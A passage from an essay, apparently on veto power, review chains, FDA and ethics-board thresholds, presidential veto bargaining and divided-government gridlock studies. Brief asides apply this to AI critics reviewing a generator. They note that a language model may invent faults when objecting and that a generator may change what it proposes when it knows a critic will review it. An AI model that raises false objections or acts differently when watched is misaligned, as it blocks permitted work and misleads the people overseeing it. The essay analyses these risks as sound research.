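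Sah and Stiglitz find that simple majority rule is best when reviewers make the two errors equally often and accepting every proposal would bring no net gain or loss. A worse set of proposals calls for a larger majority. Requiring only a single approval, or requiring unanimity, is seldom best. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on hierarchies and polyarchies, likewise concludes that using either one is usually inefficient.

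In principle, a committee can make its mistakes extremely rare by adding enough members. This works if, for example, each reviewer approves 90% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones, and the committee requires a fixed share of approvals between those figures. The chances of rejecting a good proposal and of approving a bad one then both shrink towards zero as members join. Under unanimity, however, every new member makes a good proposal less likely to pass. Sah and Stiglitz point out that perfect decisions would take an unlimited number of reviewers, all of whom would have to be paid.

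### When reviewers make the same mistakes

All of these figures depend on the assumption that reviewers make mistakes independently. But people who read the same incomplete file or trained in the same school may well make the same mistakes. Sah warns that people who share information may also contaminate one another's judgement.

Suppose the reviewers judge independently in half of all cases, and in the other half they share one verdict that is as reliable as a single reviewer's. The results are then closer to a single reviewer's than they would be if the reviewers always judged independently.

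| Arrangement | Good proposals that pass: independent errors | Good proposals that pass: half of verdicts shared | Bad proposals that pass: independent errors | Bad proposals that pass: half of verdicts shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two in series | 81% | 86% | 9% | 20% |
| Five in series | 59% | 75% | 0.2% | 15% |
| Two in parallel | 99% | 95% | 51% | 41% |
| Four of five must approve | 92% | 91% | 3% | 17% |

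When reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, a chain of them blocks fewer good proposals than the independent model predicts, but it also passes many more bad ones. It will pass at least 15% of bad proposals however many reviewers it has, because their shared verdict lets those through. If the reviewers always reached the same verdict, five would do no better than one, which is a reason to doubt that five AI critics copied from one model would protect much better than one would.

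Reviewers may all miss the same well-hidden fault in a bad proposal, yet each object to sound work for different reasons. If half of the verdicts on bad proposals are shared and those on good ones are independent, five reviewers in series pass only 59% of the good proposals but still pass 15% of the bad. The chain then blocks as many good proposals as it would if all verdicts were independent, but gives much less protection against bad ones.

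A chain of approvals screens out fewer bad proposals when the approvers are specialists. Suppose that an engineer, a lawyer, an accountant and two others must all approve a proposal, and that each bad proposal has one fault that only the relevant specialist can recognise. That specialist misses it 30% of the time, while each of the others treats the proposal as sound and approves it with 90% probability. The chain still passes 59% of good proposals, but it now passes 20% of bad ones instead of 0.2%. Requiring only four approvals would let through 74% of bad proposals, because the others could outvote the only person who had seen the fault. A single objection therefore deserves more weight when the other approvers lack the expertise to recognise the fault.

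### The price of consent

Majority rule may be a good way to correct mistakes, but people also want a veto to protect themselves from one another. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock considered how much agreement a group should require for that purpose. They imagine a person who chooses the rules in advance and expects to win some decisions and lose others.

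That person faces two kinds of cost. Buchanan and Tullock call the losses that other people's decisions impose external costs. For example, if any resident could order repairs to their own street at the city's expense, each would order too many, since neighbours would pay most of the bill. External costs fall as more people have to agree, and they reach zero under unanimity because anyone can refuse a decision that would harm them. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise as more people have to agree. The best rule requires agreement from the share of the group that keeps the total of the two costs lowest.

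In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explain why these costs rise most steeply near unanimity. Suppose a plan would bring ten people a total gain of 100. If all ten must agree, each can threaten to block the plan, and so has a reason to demand most of the gain. If eight are enough, the others can replace someone who asks for too much. Some cities allow 20% of nearby property owners to block an exception to the zoning rules, so about 80% must go along with it. Buchanan and Tullock think this is much easier to obtain than everyone's consent.

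They would use different rules for different decisions. A person might insist on near unanimity before a government could alter established property rights, where a single decision could be ruinous, and accept a lower threshold for ordinary public services. If there were no decision-making costs, *The Calculus of Consent* would recommend unanimity throughout, as *The Rule of Unanimity* explains. But Buchanan and Tullock count the value of agreements that never happen among those costs, and they suspect that this cost could approach infinity in a large group under unanimity. Hamilton's complaint about Rhode Island was partly about this cost.

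Buchanan and Tullock's argument depends on people having different interests. They observe that if everyone sought the common good and could easily tell what it was, letting one person make every decision might appear perfectly rational. Sah and Stiglitz give a reason to hesitate even then, because one well-meaning person can be wrong. The two theories treat a lone objection differently. If four equally able reviewers approve and one objects, the objector is probably mistaken, but a landowner who objects to losing a field may be right about the loss however many neighbours vote the other way. An AI critic has no such personal interest at stake, so its objection is better treated as evidence about the proposal than as a refusal of consent.

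### When another reviewer is worth having

Each reviewer added to a chain sees only the proposals the others have passed. These include few of the bad ones but most of the good ones, which the new reviewer may reject by mistake. With 80 good and 20 bad proposals, and reviewers who err independently at the same rates as before, the benefit of adding reviewers shrinks quickly.

| Reviewer added to the chain | Good proposals stopped | Bad proposals stopped | Harm from a bad proposal, relative to the benefit of a good one, above which the reviewer is worth adding |
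|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8.0 | 14.0 | 0.6 times |
| Second | 7.2 | 4.2 | 1.7 times |
| Third | 6.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 times |
| Fourth | 5.8 | 0.4 | 15 times |
| Fifth | 5.2 | 0.1 | 46 times |

If a bad proposal does ten times as much harm as a good one does good, the chain should have three reviewers. A fifth reviewer, though just as able as the first, would be wrong in about 98% of their objections. Sah and Stiglitz show that a chain should be shorter when proposals are better or review is more expensive.

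These thresholds leave out the work and time that reviews take. A chain drops a proposal at the first refusal, so five reviewers in series would carry out about 3.6 reviews per proposal, while a committee of five always carries out five. But each reviewer in a chain has to wait for the one before, and a delay can reduce the value of a good proposal, as in a race for a patent. Committee members can work at the same time, although they may lose some of that advantage if they have to confer.

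Shared errors make an extra reviewer less worthwhile. When half of the verdicts are shared, a second reviewer in series stops half as many proposals, both good and bad, as an independent one would. The break-even level of harm stays at 1.7 times, but the second review takes just as much work for half the effect.

A late reviewer can still be valuable by checking for something the earlier reviewers did not. Suppose ten of the 20 bad proposals have a legal fault that four general reviewers cannot recognise, so they treat these proposals as sound. Between six and seven of the ten will reach a lawyer placed fifth in the chain. Suppose the lawyer catches 70% of them and wrongly stops 10% of the good proposals. Ignoring its cost, the lawyer's review is then worth having if a bad proposal does at least about 1.1 times as much harm as a good one does good. For a fifth general reviewer, the harm had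 to be at least 46 times the good.

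## Why a reviewer may object too often

The reviewers in Sah and Stiglitz's model reject good proposals only by mistake. Real reviewers may also reject them because they want a different outcome, because others will blame them for a bad approval but not for a bad refusal, or because refusing may bring a better offer. Better information reduces mistakes but does little about these motives, each of which needs a different remedy.

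### A reviewer with other goals

A player at 2 on Tsebelis's line will reject any increase from a status quo of 6, however well designed the proposal is. The proposer can make a different proposal, or whoever set up the review can appoint a reviewer who shares the proposer's goals.

Appointing a like-minded reviewer makes sense when the review is meant to catch mistakes, but not when it is meant to protect people from each other. A veto over a new road would give a landowner no protection if it were held by someone who wanted the road built.

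People who share a goal can still disagree about which error is worse. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) observe that patients dying of pancreatic cancer may worry less about an experimental drug's side effects than the company selling it does, because its shareholders would pay for any wrongful-death lawsuits. The officials who decide whether to approve the drug also have their own risks to consider.

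### Blame for approvals but not for refusals

A bad approval is easier to blame on someone than a bad refusal, because it is easier to see. Families can find out who approved a drug that killed a relative, but nobody can tell which patients a refused drug would have saved.

Suppose that approving a bad drug and refusing a good one do equal harm to the public, so that approval is right whenever a drug is more likely to be good than bad. An official who expects ten times as much blame for approving a bad drug as for refusing a good one is safer refusing any drug that is less than 91% likely to be good. Even a competent official who wants exactly what the public wants can have this incentive.

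Montazerhodjat and Lo examined whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is too strict. By convention, a clinical trial gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing, and its designers recruit enough patients to give an effective drug a chance of about 80%. Montazerhodjat and Lo used 2010 data on the burden of disease in the United States to estimate the harm of approving an ineffective drug and of rejecting an effective one. They then calculated the threshold and trial size that would minimize the expected harm to patients for 25 of the 30 leading causes of death.

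The table gives some of their thresholds. The last column is a separate calculation of how often an effective drug would fail if the trial stayed the same size, although their model adjusts the size too.

| Threshold | Chance that an ineffective drug passes | Chance that an effective drug fails |
|---|---|---|
| Best for prostate cancer | 1.2% | 29% |
| Conventional | 2.5% | 20% |
| Best for hypertensive heart disease | 8.1% | 8% |
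| Best for cirrhosis of the liver | 16.6% | 3% |
| Best for pancreatic cancer | 27.9% | 1% |

The later journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), puts the best threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

These results support the complaint about excessive caution for the deadliest diseases but contradict it for prostate cancer. A single threshold for all diseases will be too strict for some and too lax for others, whatever officials fear. If fear of blame explained the threshold, we would expect it to be too strict for every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that the conventional figures came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, so habit may explain them as well as blame does. They compare the harm from the two errors but do not examine officials' motives.

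Research ethics boards, called institutional review boards in the United States, assess whether studies adequately protect participants. They have a similar incentive, because a board may have to answer for a participant's death, but hardly anyone will blame it if a useful treatment arrives a year late.

Researchers disagree about whether the boards cause much delay. *Responses to Commentaries on “Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It”* answers a critic, Tsan, who sees no evidence that the boards delay clinical trials. It cites a large multisite study in which the median time from the first planning call to a central board's approval was 216 days. But that period can include time the researchers spent preparing their application.

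Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, timed submission and approval separately for one study at 14 sites. The local researchers took 45 days on average to submit the study, and the boards took 14 days to approve it. This was a quality improvement study, and twelve of the boards approved it through an expedited procedure, so they might take much longer to approve a drug trial. Patel and colleagues suggest that unclear definitions and differing readings of the regulations may have delayed the submissions. If so, the review system caused some of the delay even though the boards worked quickly.

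Extra review may not save ethics boards any time. *Scientific Review Committees as part of institutional review of human participant research* describes seven sites that tried out committees to assess the science of proposed studies. The boards' median review time rose from 24 to 30 days. The boards still approved about 40% of studies within 22 days, as before, so the delay fell on the slower ones. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the sites may have contributed.

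A slow board can still approve most of what it reviews. Swedish committees that review animal experiments approved the great majority of applications between 1989 and 2000, according to *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*. They approved 18.1% only after changes, most of which were meant to reduce the animals' suffering ("refinement"). Some people took the high approval rate to mean that the committees did not work well, while others replied that there is no standard for how many applications a committee should reject. The figures make a habit of blanket refusal unlikely, but they don't show whether the changes were worth the effort.

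Making reviewers answer for refusals as well as approvals would remedy one-sided blame. An agency could follow up on what it refuses and publish the estimated harm from those refusals next to the harm from its bad approvals. It could also set approval thresholds by disease, as Montazerhodjat and Lo propose, so that an official who approves a risky drug for a deadly illness can point to a published rule. The information needed to hold ethics boards to account in this way is missing. *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review* notes that no national mechanism gathers systematic evidence on how their reviews affect research.

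### Refusing in order to get a better offer

A president may veto a bill that he prefers to the status quo because he expects Congress to come back with one he likes more. The political scientist Charles Cameron, in *The Presidential Veto*, calls these repeated rounds of bills and vetoes "sequential veto bargaining". Vetoing an acceptable bill is risky, because Congress may give up and pass nothing.

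*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) gives an example, shown here with its figures multiplied by 100. The status quo is at 0 and Congress wants 100. Congress does not know whether the president is a moderate with an ideal point of 60 or an extremist with an ideal point of 25. The moderate would accept 100, because it is 40 away from his ideal point and the status quo is 60 away. The extremist would accept nothing above 50. If Congress can make only one offer and cannot override a veto, it will offer 100 if it thinks the president is probably a moderate, and 50 if it thinks he is probably an extremist.

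Now suppose that Congress offers 100 and can try again after a veto, unless the bill loses its place on the agenda. If Congress takes a veto as a sign that the president is an extremist, it will offer 50 next. A moderate president would prefer that, since 50 is only 10 away from his ideal point. If the bill has a 30% chance of being lost, his expected distance after a veto is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 25, which is better than the 40 he gets by signing. If the chance is 70%, the expected distance is 45, so he signs, and at 60% he is indifferent.

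Congress can do the same calculation, so it has reason to doubt what an early veto means. In Cameron's fuller model, which allows for many types of president, some still veto bills they prefer to the status quo. The tactic works only while Congress is unsure what the president wants. If Congress knew, a veto would give it no new information, and Congress would make the same offer however many rounds there were.

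Presidents vetoed 434 bills between 1945 and 1992, which Cameron puts at about 2% of the bills Congress passed. The rate was as high as 20% for very important bills under divided government, when the president's opponents control Congress. A veto usually kills a minor bill, but Congress often revises an important one and passes it again. Wikisum's *Cameron*, a set of student notes on his book about veto bargaining, reports concessions in 80% of the bills that Congress passed again. *Testing the Models* (2010), a chapter of that book, also estimates concessions from legislators' votes on the original bills and their successors, and confirms that concessions were important.

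Veto threats bring concessions too. In *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000) studied 443 bills, 106 of which presidents had threatened to veto. Congress conceded nothing on 33 of those, something on 63 and everything on 10. Presidents vetoed all 33 bills on which Congress had conceded nothing, but signed 27 of the 63 on which it had conceded something. The sample deliberately included every vetoed bill above a minimum level of importance but only some of the signed ones. After correcting for this, Cameron and colleagues estimate that presidents signed 53% of all threatened bills after Congress had conceded some, but not all, of what they asked for.

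These studies show that presidents often win concessions by refusing a bill or threatening to refuse it. We can't tell from them how often presidents reject bills they would have accepted, because a president who sincerely objects wins concessions in the same way as one who is bluffing.

In *Sequential Veto Bargaining and Blame Game Politics as Explanations of Presidential Vetoes*, Gilmour doubts that bargaining explains most vetoes. He read news reports from when Congress passed each bill, for six Congresses under divided government. Among vetoes of bills that weren't minor, reporters had described 30 as certain and 17 as threatened, and had expressed doubt about only 13. He also checked 86 fairly important bills that became law. None had looked certain to be vetoed, and only one had passed under a veto threat. Gilmour concludes that Congress often passed bills it knew the president would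 veto, to make him look bad to voters. But his test starts when a bill passes, so it misses any concessions Congress had already made in response to a threat.

Limiting the number of rounds removes the reason to bluff. In the last round the moderate president gains nothing by pretending to be an extremist, so he signs the bill at 100. Cameron's theory therefore predicts fewer vetoes of important bills at the end of a legislative session. Cameron and McCarty report that his tests supported this prediction.

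But limiting the number of offers also prevents some useful compromises. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the president is an extremist. If Congress can make only one offer, it asks for 100, and 40% of the time nothing passes. If it can make a second offer, with a 70% chance of losing the bill after a veto, a moderate president still signs the first bill and an extremist sometimes gets a second one he can accept, so the failure rate falls to 28%. Requiring reviewers to state all their objections in the first round, and to raise new ones later only about what has changed, could keep some of this benefit. A review deadline also limits bargaining, but neither rule would stop a language model from inventing faults, which has other causes.

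### When many owners can each refuse

In the 1990s many shops in Moscow stood empty while kiosks on the pavement outside were full of goods. The legal scholar Michael Heller (1998) explained this with a theory of the **anticommons**, a resource that many owners can each stop others from using. An anticommons tends to go unused, whereas people overuse a commons, such as a fishery, because nobody can keep anyone else out.

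This can happen even if every owner wants the shops open. Suppose the most that possible tenants would pay for a shop is spread evenly from 0 to 100. A tenant needs permission from everyone with rights over the shop, and each of them separately sets the fee that brings them the most money.

| Owners whose permission a tenant needs | Total fee | Share of tenants who rent | Owners' combined income per possible tenant |
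|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 2 | 67 | 33% | 22 |
| 4 | 80 | 20% | 16 |
| 9 | 90 | 10% | 9 |

The owners would earn more together if they kept the total fee at 50, but each would then gain by charging a little more. Limiting the rounds of bargaining would not solve this, because the owners in the example set their fees only once. They would do better to put their rights under one manager, or to let a large majority of them set a fee for all.

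Moscow may not be a good example. In *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, Sawers (2010) argues that kiosks were common because they cost less to set up when credit was scarce, and because taxes, corruption and organised crime discouraged larger businesses. If Sawers is right, giving each shop a single owner would not have filled many of them. The reasoning about fees still holds wherever several people must each give permission and cannot agree on a joint price.

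### Vetoes that are seldom used

Proposers plan around a veto, so it can change the result even when no one uses it. If Congress knows that the president is the extremist in the earlier example, it offers 50 and he signs. His power has moved the result from 100 to 50 without a veto. If his ideal point were below 0, Congress would have no reason to pass a bill, and again there would be no veto. Cameron and McCarty conclude that we can't tell how much power a veto gives from how often it is used.

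A reviewer who rarely objects may have led people to improve many proposals or drop bad ones before review, but may also have deterred good ones. According to a commentary from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), which favours free markets, Montazerhodjat and Lo understate the harm done by the FDA's caution because their model takes the supply of new drugs as given. The commentary's objection is that larger trials cost more and so discourage companies from developing drugs. The excerpt from the commentary gives no estimate of how many drugs are lost this way.

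A count of the boards' objections also can't show whether time spent preparing for review was useful. The researchers in Patel and colleagues' study may have spent some of their 45 days making the project safer for participants and some on needless paperwork. A high count can mislead too, because Congress may pass bills that it wants the president to veto.

To measure a veto's effect, one has to compare results with and without it. Cameron points out that this is hard for the American presidency, because every president has had the veto, and suggests that comparisons between states could help. Developers of an AI pipeline can compare directly by running the same tasks with and without the critic. They also need to tell the generator in advance whether a critic will review its work, since knowing this may change what it proposes.

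## Divided government and the vetocracy thesis

If opposed interests cause gridlock, it should be worst when rival parties hold the vetoes. Americans call it **divided government** when the president's party lacks a majority in the House, the Senate or both. *Polarized We Govern?* (Binder 2014) reports that government was divided 14% of the time between 1897 and 1954 and two-thirds of the time between 1955 and 1990. Most political scientists assumed that divided government stopped laws from passing, until one of them tested the assumption by counting the laws.

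### Mayhew's 267 laws

In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew asked whether Congress passes fewer important laws when the parties split control of government. He listed the laws that journalists had called important in their end-of-year reviews, then added laws that policy specialists judged important in later books and articles. He left out routine spending bills and short extensions of existing laws.

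Mayhew's list came to 267 laws from 1947 to 1990. *The Legislative Impact of Divided Government* (Edwards, Barrett and Peake, 1997) gives his count for each Congress, the two-year period between elections. These counts average 12.8 laws under unified government and 11.7 under divided government. Mayhew concluded that party control made little difference, because legislators want achievements to show their voters whoever holds the other branch. He found that public moods and the stage of a president's term mattered more.

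This result is consistent with Krehbiel's theory, in which the gridlock interval does not depend on party labels. But Mayhew counted only laws that passed, so his figures could not show how much Congress had left undone.

### Bills that failed

Edwards and colleagues objected that Mayhew had looked for obstruction only among laws that passed. They searched a yearly record of Congress for 1947 to 1992 and found more than 2,000 failed bills to examine further. They kept those that Congress had seriously considered, usually in committee hearings, and that would have been important if passed. The president had taken a position on 519 of these.

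The table gives simple averages of their figures, alongside Mayhew's laws for the same years.

| Average per Congress, 1947–92 | Unified government | Divided government |
|---|---|---|
| Major laws passed | 12.8 | 11.4 |
| Major bills that failed and the president opposed | 3.4 | 13.3 |
| Major bills that failed although the president supported them | 15.0 | 11.9 |
| Failed bills for each law passed | 1.4 | 2.2 |

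The first row supports Mayhew and the second contradicts him, although both describe the same Congresses. After adjusting for the budget, the stage of the president's term and the activist mood of the 1960s and early 1970s, Edwards and colleagues estimated that divided government adds 6.7 failures per Congress among bills the president opposes, but found no significant effect on bills the president supports. In a similar analysis, the odds that a major bill would fail rose from 1.7 to 1 under unified government to about 2.5 to 1 under divided government, a modest increase in the failure rate from 63% to 71%.

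Presidents stopped more than 90% of the major bills they opposed, whether government was divided or unified. But they opposed 37% of the important legislation before Congress under divided government, compared with 12% under unified government.

It is hard to tell how many of these bills would have passed under unified government. Edwards and colleagues compare the extra 6.7 failures with the 11.9 major laws that Mayhew found in an average Congress, and suggest that unified government might have passed 56% more. But in all their periods of divided government except one, a Republican president faced Democrats who controlled at least one chamber. A Democratic president would have signed many of the bills that failed, but a Republican Congress would probably never have held hearings on them, so under unified Republican government they would neither have passed nor been counted as failures.

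### Issues left unresolved

Binder started from the problems Congress faced instead of counting bills. Her method, introduced in *The Dynamics of Legislative Gridlock, 1947–96* (1999), takes every legislative issue that the *New York Times* discussed in its unsigned editorials. An issue is salient if the *Times* wrote about it at least four times during a Congress. The gridlock score is the share of salient issues on which Congress and the president had not acted by the end of that Congress.

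Binder later extended the scores to 2012. They rose over the decades and peaked in 1999–2000 and 2011–12, both periods of divided government, when almost three-quarters of salient issues went unresolved. Yet 60% also went unresolved in 2003–04, when Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency. The average under unified government was 40%.

In Binder's statistical model, gridlock rises when the parties move further apart and when the House and Senate disagree. Divided government also seems to increase gridlock, but the result just misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07 on a one-tailed test). It would meet that standard if the 2003–04 Congress were excluded. Binder suspects that Senate Democrats' use of the filibuster explains why that Congress is an exception. Only three of the unresolved issues were filibustered on the Senate floor, though leaders may have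 dropped others because they expected a filibuster.

The measure depends on one newspaper's idea of what Congress ought to deal with. Binder checked that the paper had not started publishing more editorials, which would have inflated the list. A harder problem is that one disagreement can count as a failure several times. If Congress fails to reform immigration in one term, the editorial writers are likely to raise it again in the next.

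A weak response also counts as a success in the gridlock score. In 2012 Congress renewed the federal highway programme for two years instead of the traditional six because it could not agree on how to pay for it. Binder counted this as a success, and therefore thinks that Congress's gridlock score of 71% is probably too low.

### Polarization and seats

Jones (2001), in *Party Polarization and Legislative Gridlock*, argued that divided government had been blamed for gridlock caused by party polarization. When a president's party needs votes from the other party to end a filibuster, those votes are harder to find if the parties' positions don't overlap. Bills can pass easily even under divided government if the parties agree.

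Jones tested this on 230 major proposals from 1975 to 1998. For each one, he measured polarization as the gap between the percentages of Democrats and Republicans who voted for it. When considered alone, divided government raised the chance of failure by 12 percentage points, but that effect disappeared once he controlled for polarization and the share of seats held by the president's party.

In his estimates, the effect of the gap between the parties depends on how many Senate seats the president's party holds. With no gap, a proposal has about a 4% chance of failing, whatever the balance of seats. If the president's party has 41% of the seats, failure becomes more likely than success once the gap exceeds 48 points. With 51%, the gap has to exceed 71 points. With 61%, which is enough to end a filibuster, success is always more likely.

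This is a weaker defence of divided government than it first appears. A president whose party has 41% of the Senate always faces a divided government, so Jones has partly replaced a crude measure of the opposition's strength with a finer one. Members may also vote on party lines because they know a bill will fail and want to make a point to voters. In that case, gridlock would be causing some of the polarization in his data.

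### Which laws count

The disagreement also depends on what counts as a major law. Howell, Adler and colleagues (2000), in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*, analyzed Mayhew's two sweeps separately. They found that divided government reduced the number of laws that people at the time considered landmarks by about 30%, but was associated with an increase in laws that only later writers considered landmarks. Mayhew had added the two together, so the effects cancelled out.

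Howell and colleagues prefer the first list for studying how Congress works. That seems right, because legislators deciding whether to block a bill can only go by how important it looks at the time. They then sorted all 17,663 public laws of 1945 to 1994 into four levels of importance. Divided government again cut the number of landmark laws by about 30%. It had no real effect on the number of laws that were important but not landmarks, and increased the number of trivial ones.

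A count of all laws can hide a fall in the most important ones. Craig (2023), in *Governing Through Gridlock*, cites a finding that a fifth of the laws Congress passed between 2005 and 2010 named post offices. Craig studied 165,000 bills from 13 state legislatures, in seven sessions between 1880 and 1997. Legislators introduced as many bills under divided government as under unified government, but the share about a particular district rose by 5 percentage points, while the share that would change policy across the state fell by 6. One of the district bills let a Minnesota city spend development funds on a wastewater plant.

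Craig argues that legislators who expect a statewide bill to fail turn to local projects that nobody has much reason to oppose. If Craig is right, studies of failed bills miss part of the effect, because legislators never write some of the bills they expect to fail.

### Why the studies disagree

Even when everyone agrees on which laws passed, estimates of gridlock can depend on whether they account for the number of bills proposed. Suppose a unified Congress considers 20 major bills and passes 12, while a divided Congress considers 30 and passes 12. By Mayhew's method, which counts laws passed, there is no difference. Measured by the share of bills that fail, gridlock rises from 40% to 60%. Whether the country is worse off depends on whether the ten extra bills addressed real problems or were gestures their sponsors never expected to become law.

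The studies above use very different denominators. About 65% of the major bills in Edwards and colleagues' data failed, but only 21% of those in Jones's data did. One reason is that Jones needed recorded votes to measure polarization, so he could include only proposals that had reached a vote in both chambers. About a third of the proposals on his original list had not. He checked most of these and concluded that leaving them out did not affect his results, but data on bills that reached a vote still provide little evidence about bills that party leaders kept from reaching one.

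State budgets avoid most of these problems, because every state needs one and the deadline is known. In a Niskanen Center interview, Patricia Kirkland described her study with Justin Phillips of state budgets from 1968 to 2010, about 19% of which were late. They compared states where a small shift in votes would have changed divided government into unified government or the reverse. These states should be alike in other ways, so a difference between them is more likely to result from divided government itself. Budgets were late more often under divided government, especially when the parties were far apart, but not in states where a late budget closes the government.

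Kirkland and Phillips's study is the best evidence that divided government causes delay. But it concerns a bill that has to pass eventually, so it cannot show how many optional reforms divided government blocks.

In the same programme, Benjamin Schneer described a count of significant laws since 1789 that he made with Stephen Ansolabehere and Maxwell Palmer. Divided government was associated with about three fewer significant laws per Congress, with one fewer before 1900 and four fewer since. But it explained little of the variation over time. The president in office and the period both mattered more. By their measure, Congress was most productive from about 1927 to 1966 and has become less productive since.

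### France

France offers a comparison because its president and prime minister sometimes come from opposing camps, an arrangement called cohabitation. The prime minister needs the support of the National Assembly, so a president whose opponents win the Assembly has to appoint one of them. Baumgartner, Brouard and colleagues (2012) compared France with the United States in *Divided Government, Legislative Productivity, and Policy Change in the US and France*, using four levels of division instead of two.

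In one study, researchers called a US government strongly unified only if the president's party held the House and enough Senate seats to end a filibuster. Only six of the years they studied met this definition: 1963 to 1966 and 1977 to 1978. Congress passed an average of 17 key laws a year in those years, compared with 12 a year when the opposition held both chambers. The total number of laws showed no clear pattern.

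The number of key laws did not fall steadily as division increased, though. The average was 10.6 when the president's party held both chambers without a filibuster-proof majority, lower than when it held neither, and 5.9 when each party held one chamber. Four of the six strongly unified years fell under Kennedy and Johnson, so their high average may be due as much to the 1960s as to the size of the majority.

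The French results are similar. Division had no effect on the total number of laws, but after adjusting for other factors, Baumgartner and colleagues found fewer key laws under cohabitation. Before adjustment, however, Parliament passed 19.3 key laws per month of session when only the president was in opposition, compared with 11.5 when one side controlled everything. It passed 5.5 per month between 1997 and 2002, when a left-wing government faced both a conservative president and a conservative Senate.

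Tsebelis would not expect a French president alone to stop many laws, since the president has no veto over them. The low figure for 1997 to 2002 comes from a single government. It also depends on an unusual definition of a key law, which includes, for example, any law that the government rushed through or that somebody referred to the Constitutional Council. If fewer laws went through these procedures, the government would appear to have passed fewer key laws.

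### The shutdown of 2025

Events in the United States since 2025 help to separate the effects of divided party control from those of the Senate's voting rule. Federal agencies must stop much of their work if Congress does not renew their funding. Funding lapsed on 1 October 2025, and the shutdown lasted 43 days, the longest in American history, according to Baptist News Global. Republicans held the presidency, the House and the Senate throughout.

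Republicans had 53 senators and needed 60 votes to bring the funding bill to a final vote. Most Democrats refused to help unless Republicans extended some expiring health insurance subsidies. The shutdown ended after eight members of the Democratic caucus voted to advance a bill without the extension.

Three months before the shutdown, the same Republican majorities had passed a large tax and spending law with no Democratic votes. They used budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority, and the vice president broke a tie in the Senate. The president was also the same in both cases, and the main difference was the number of votes required. The shutdown also fits Jones's estimates, which imply that when the majority party holds 53% of the Senate, a proposal is more likely to fail than pass once the gap between the parties approaches 80 points.

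A majority of senators can change the 60-vote rule, so it is not quite an outside constraint. President Trump urged Republicans to change it during the shutdown, but their leaders declined. Some of them expected to need the filibuster when Democrats next held the majority.

The shutdown also qualifies the lesson from state budgets, where the threat of closure seemed to make legislators meet their deadlines. A painful default pushes legislators to agree only if they expect to be blamed for it. When each party thinks voters will blame the other, both can hold out while the default hurts people who have no vote on the budget.

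Two more lapses followed in 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers hopeful about avoiding gov't shutdown before Dec 11 deadline* reports three shutdowns since Trump returned to office. Funding is due to run out again on 11 December. Congress has still not finished the 12 annual spending bills and will probably pass another temporary extension (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Some Senate Democrats say they will oppose any extension that does not cut off money for the war with Iran (Henderson, 2026, *Shutdown Deadline*).

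Political Wire's *Senators See Path to Deal to Avoid Shutdown* (2026) reported that by 4 December senators of both parties were hopeful about a deal, even one that restricted the war. Hamilton complained of the same tactic in 1787. Whether the tactic is extortion or a proper check on a wartime president depends largely on one's view of the war.

Whether Congress was productive in 2025 depends on how its output is measured, as it does in the academic studies. Congress passed 38 laws that year, which AllSides' *Congressional Productivity Hits Modern Low Amid Rising Voter Frustration* (2026) reports as the fewest in a new presidency's first year in records that begin in 2010. Firstpost reports that the only year since 2001 with fewer laws was 2023, under divided government. But an opinion article, The Fulcrum's *Congress's productive 2025 (And don't let anyone tell you otherwise)*, counts 1,976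 pages of new law and calls the year productive. Congress increasingly combines many measures into one large bill, so counting laws exaggerates the decline, but counting pages is no better as a measure of what a law achieves.

### Does opposition improve the laws that pass?

Madison and Hamilton accepted that checks would stop some good laws because they expected them to stop more bad ones. The counts above cannot show whether they were right, because a bill that a president blocks appears in the data as a failure whether it was a false rejection or a correct one. Edwards and colleagues say they do not judge whether the gridlock they found was harmful.

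In every Congress from 1973 to 2016, on average more than 70% of the House's minority party voted for the bills that became law. For landmark laws the average was 66%. These figures did not fall as the parties moved apart, and divided government made little difference to them. Between 1985 and 2016, the majority parties in Congress got most of what they wanted on only about a fifth of their stated priorities, and nothing on about half.

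Bills that the minority dislikes tend to die, so those that pass would look bipartisan even if opposition did nothing to make parties cooperate. Broad support also doesn't make a law good, since both parties can agree to put off a difficult choice.

Some evidence suggests that bargaining between opposed parties makes policy worse. Baumgartner and colleagues review several studies that found more protectionist trade policy under divided government, and one that disputes this. Craig cites research in which states with divided governments were slower to adjust taxes when their finances changed. In 2011 Congress and President Obama agreed to raise the limit on federal borrowing only at the last moment. Binder records that the dispute led to the first downgrade of the US government's credit rating, and that the committee set up to find further savings then failed.

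Delay also does harm, even when a good law eventually passes. Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1990 after a 13-year impasse, most of it under divided government. The political scientist James Sundquist, whom Edwards and colleagues cite, asked whether such a law should count as a success or a failure. The act appears in Mayhew's data as a success. A fuller account would compare the final law with what might have passed earlier, and subtract the harm that pollution did in the meantime.

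However, Howell and colleagues found that divided governments passed more laws whose importance only specialists recognised later. Perhaps legislators who cannot win large public battles do useful work that attracts less attention. But these laws made the list because they had large effects, and those effects may not have been good.

Durability is not a reliable sign of quality either. A law can last because people come to value it or because its opponents lack the votes to repeal it. In 2010 Democrats passed the Affordable Care Act, which expanded health insurance, without any Republican votes. In 2017 Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, but their attempt to repeal much of the act failed in the Senate by 51 votes to 49.

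### Fukuyama's argument

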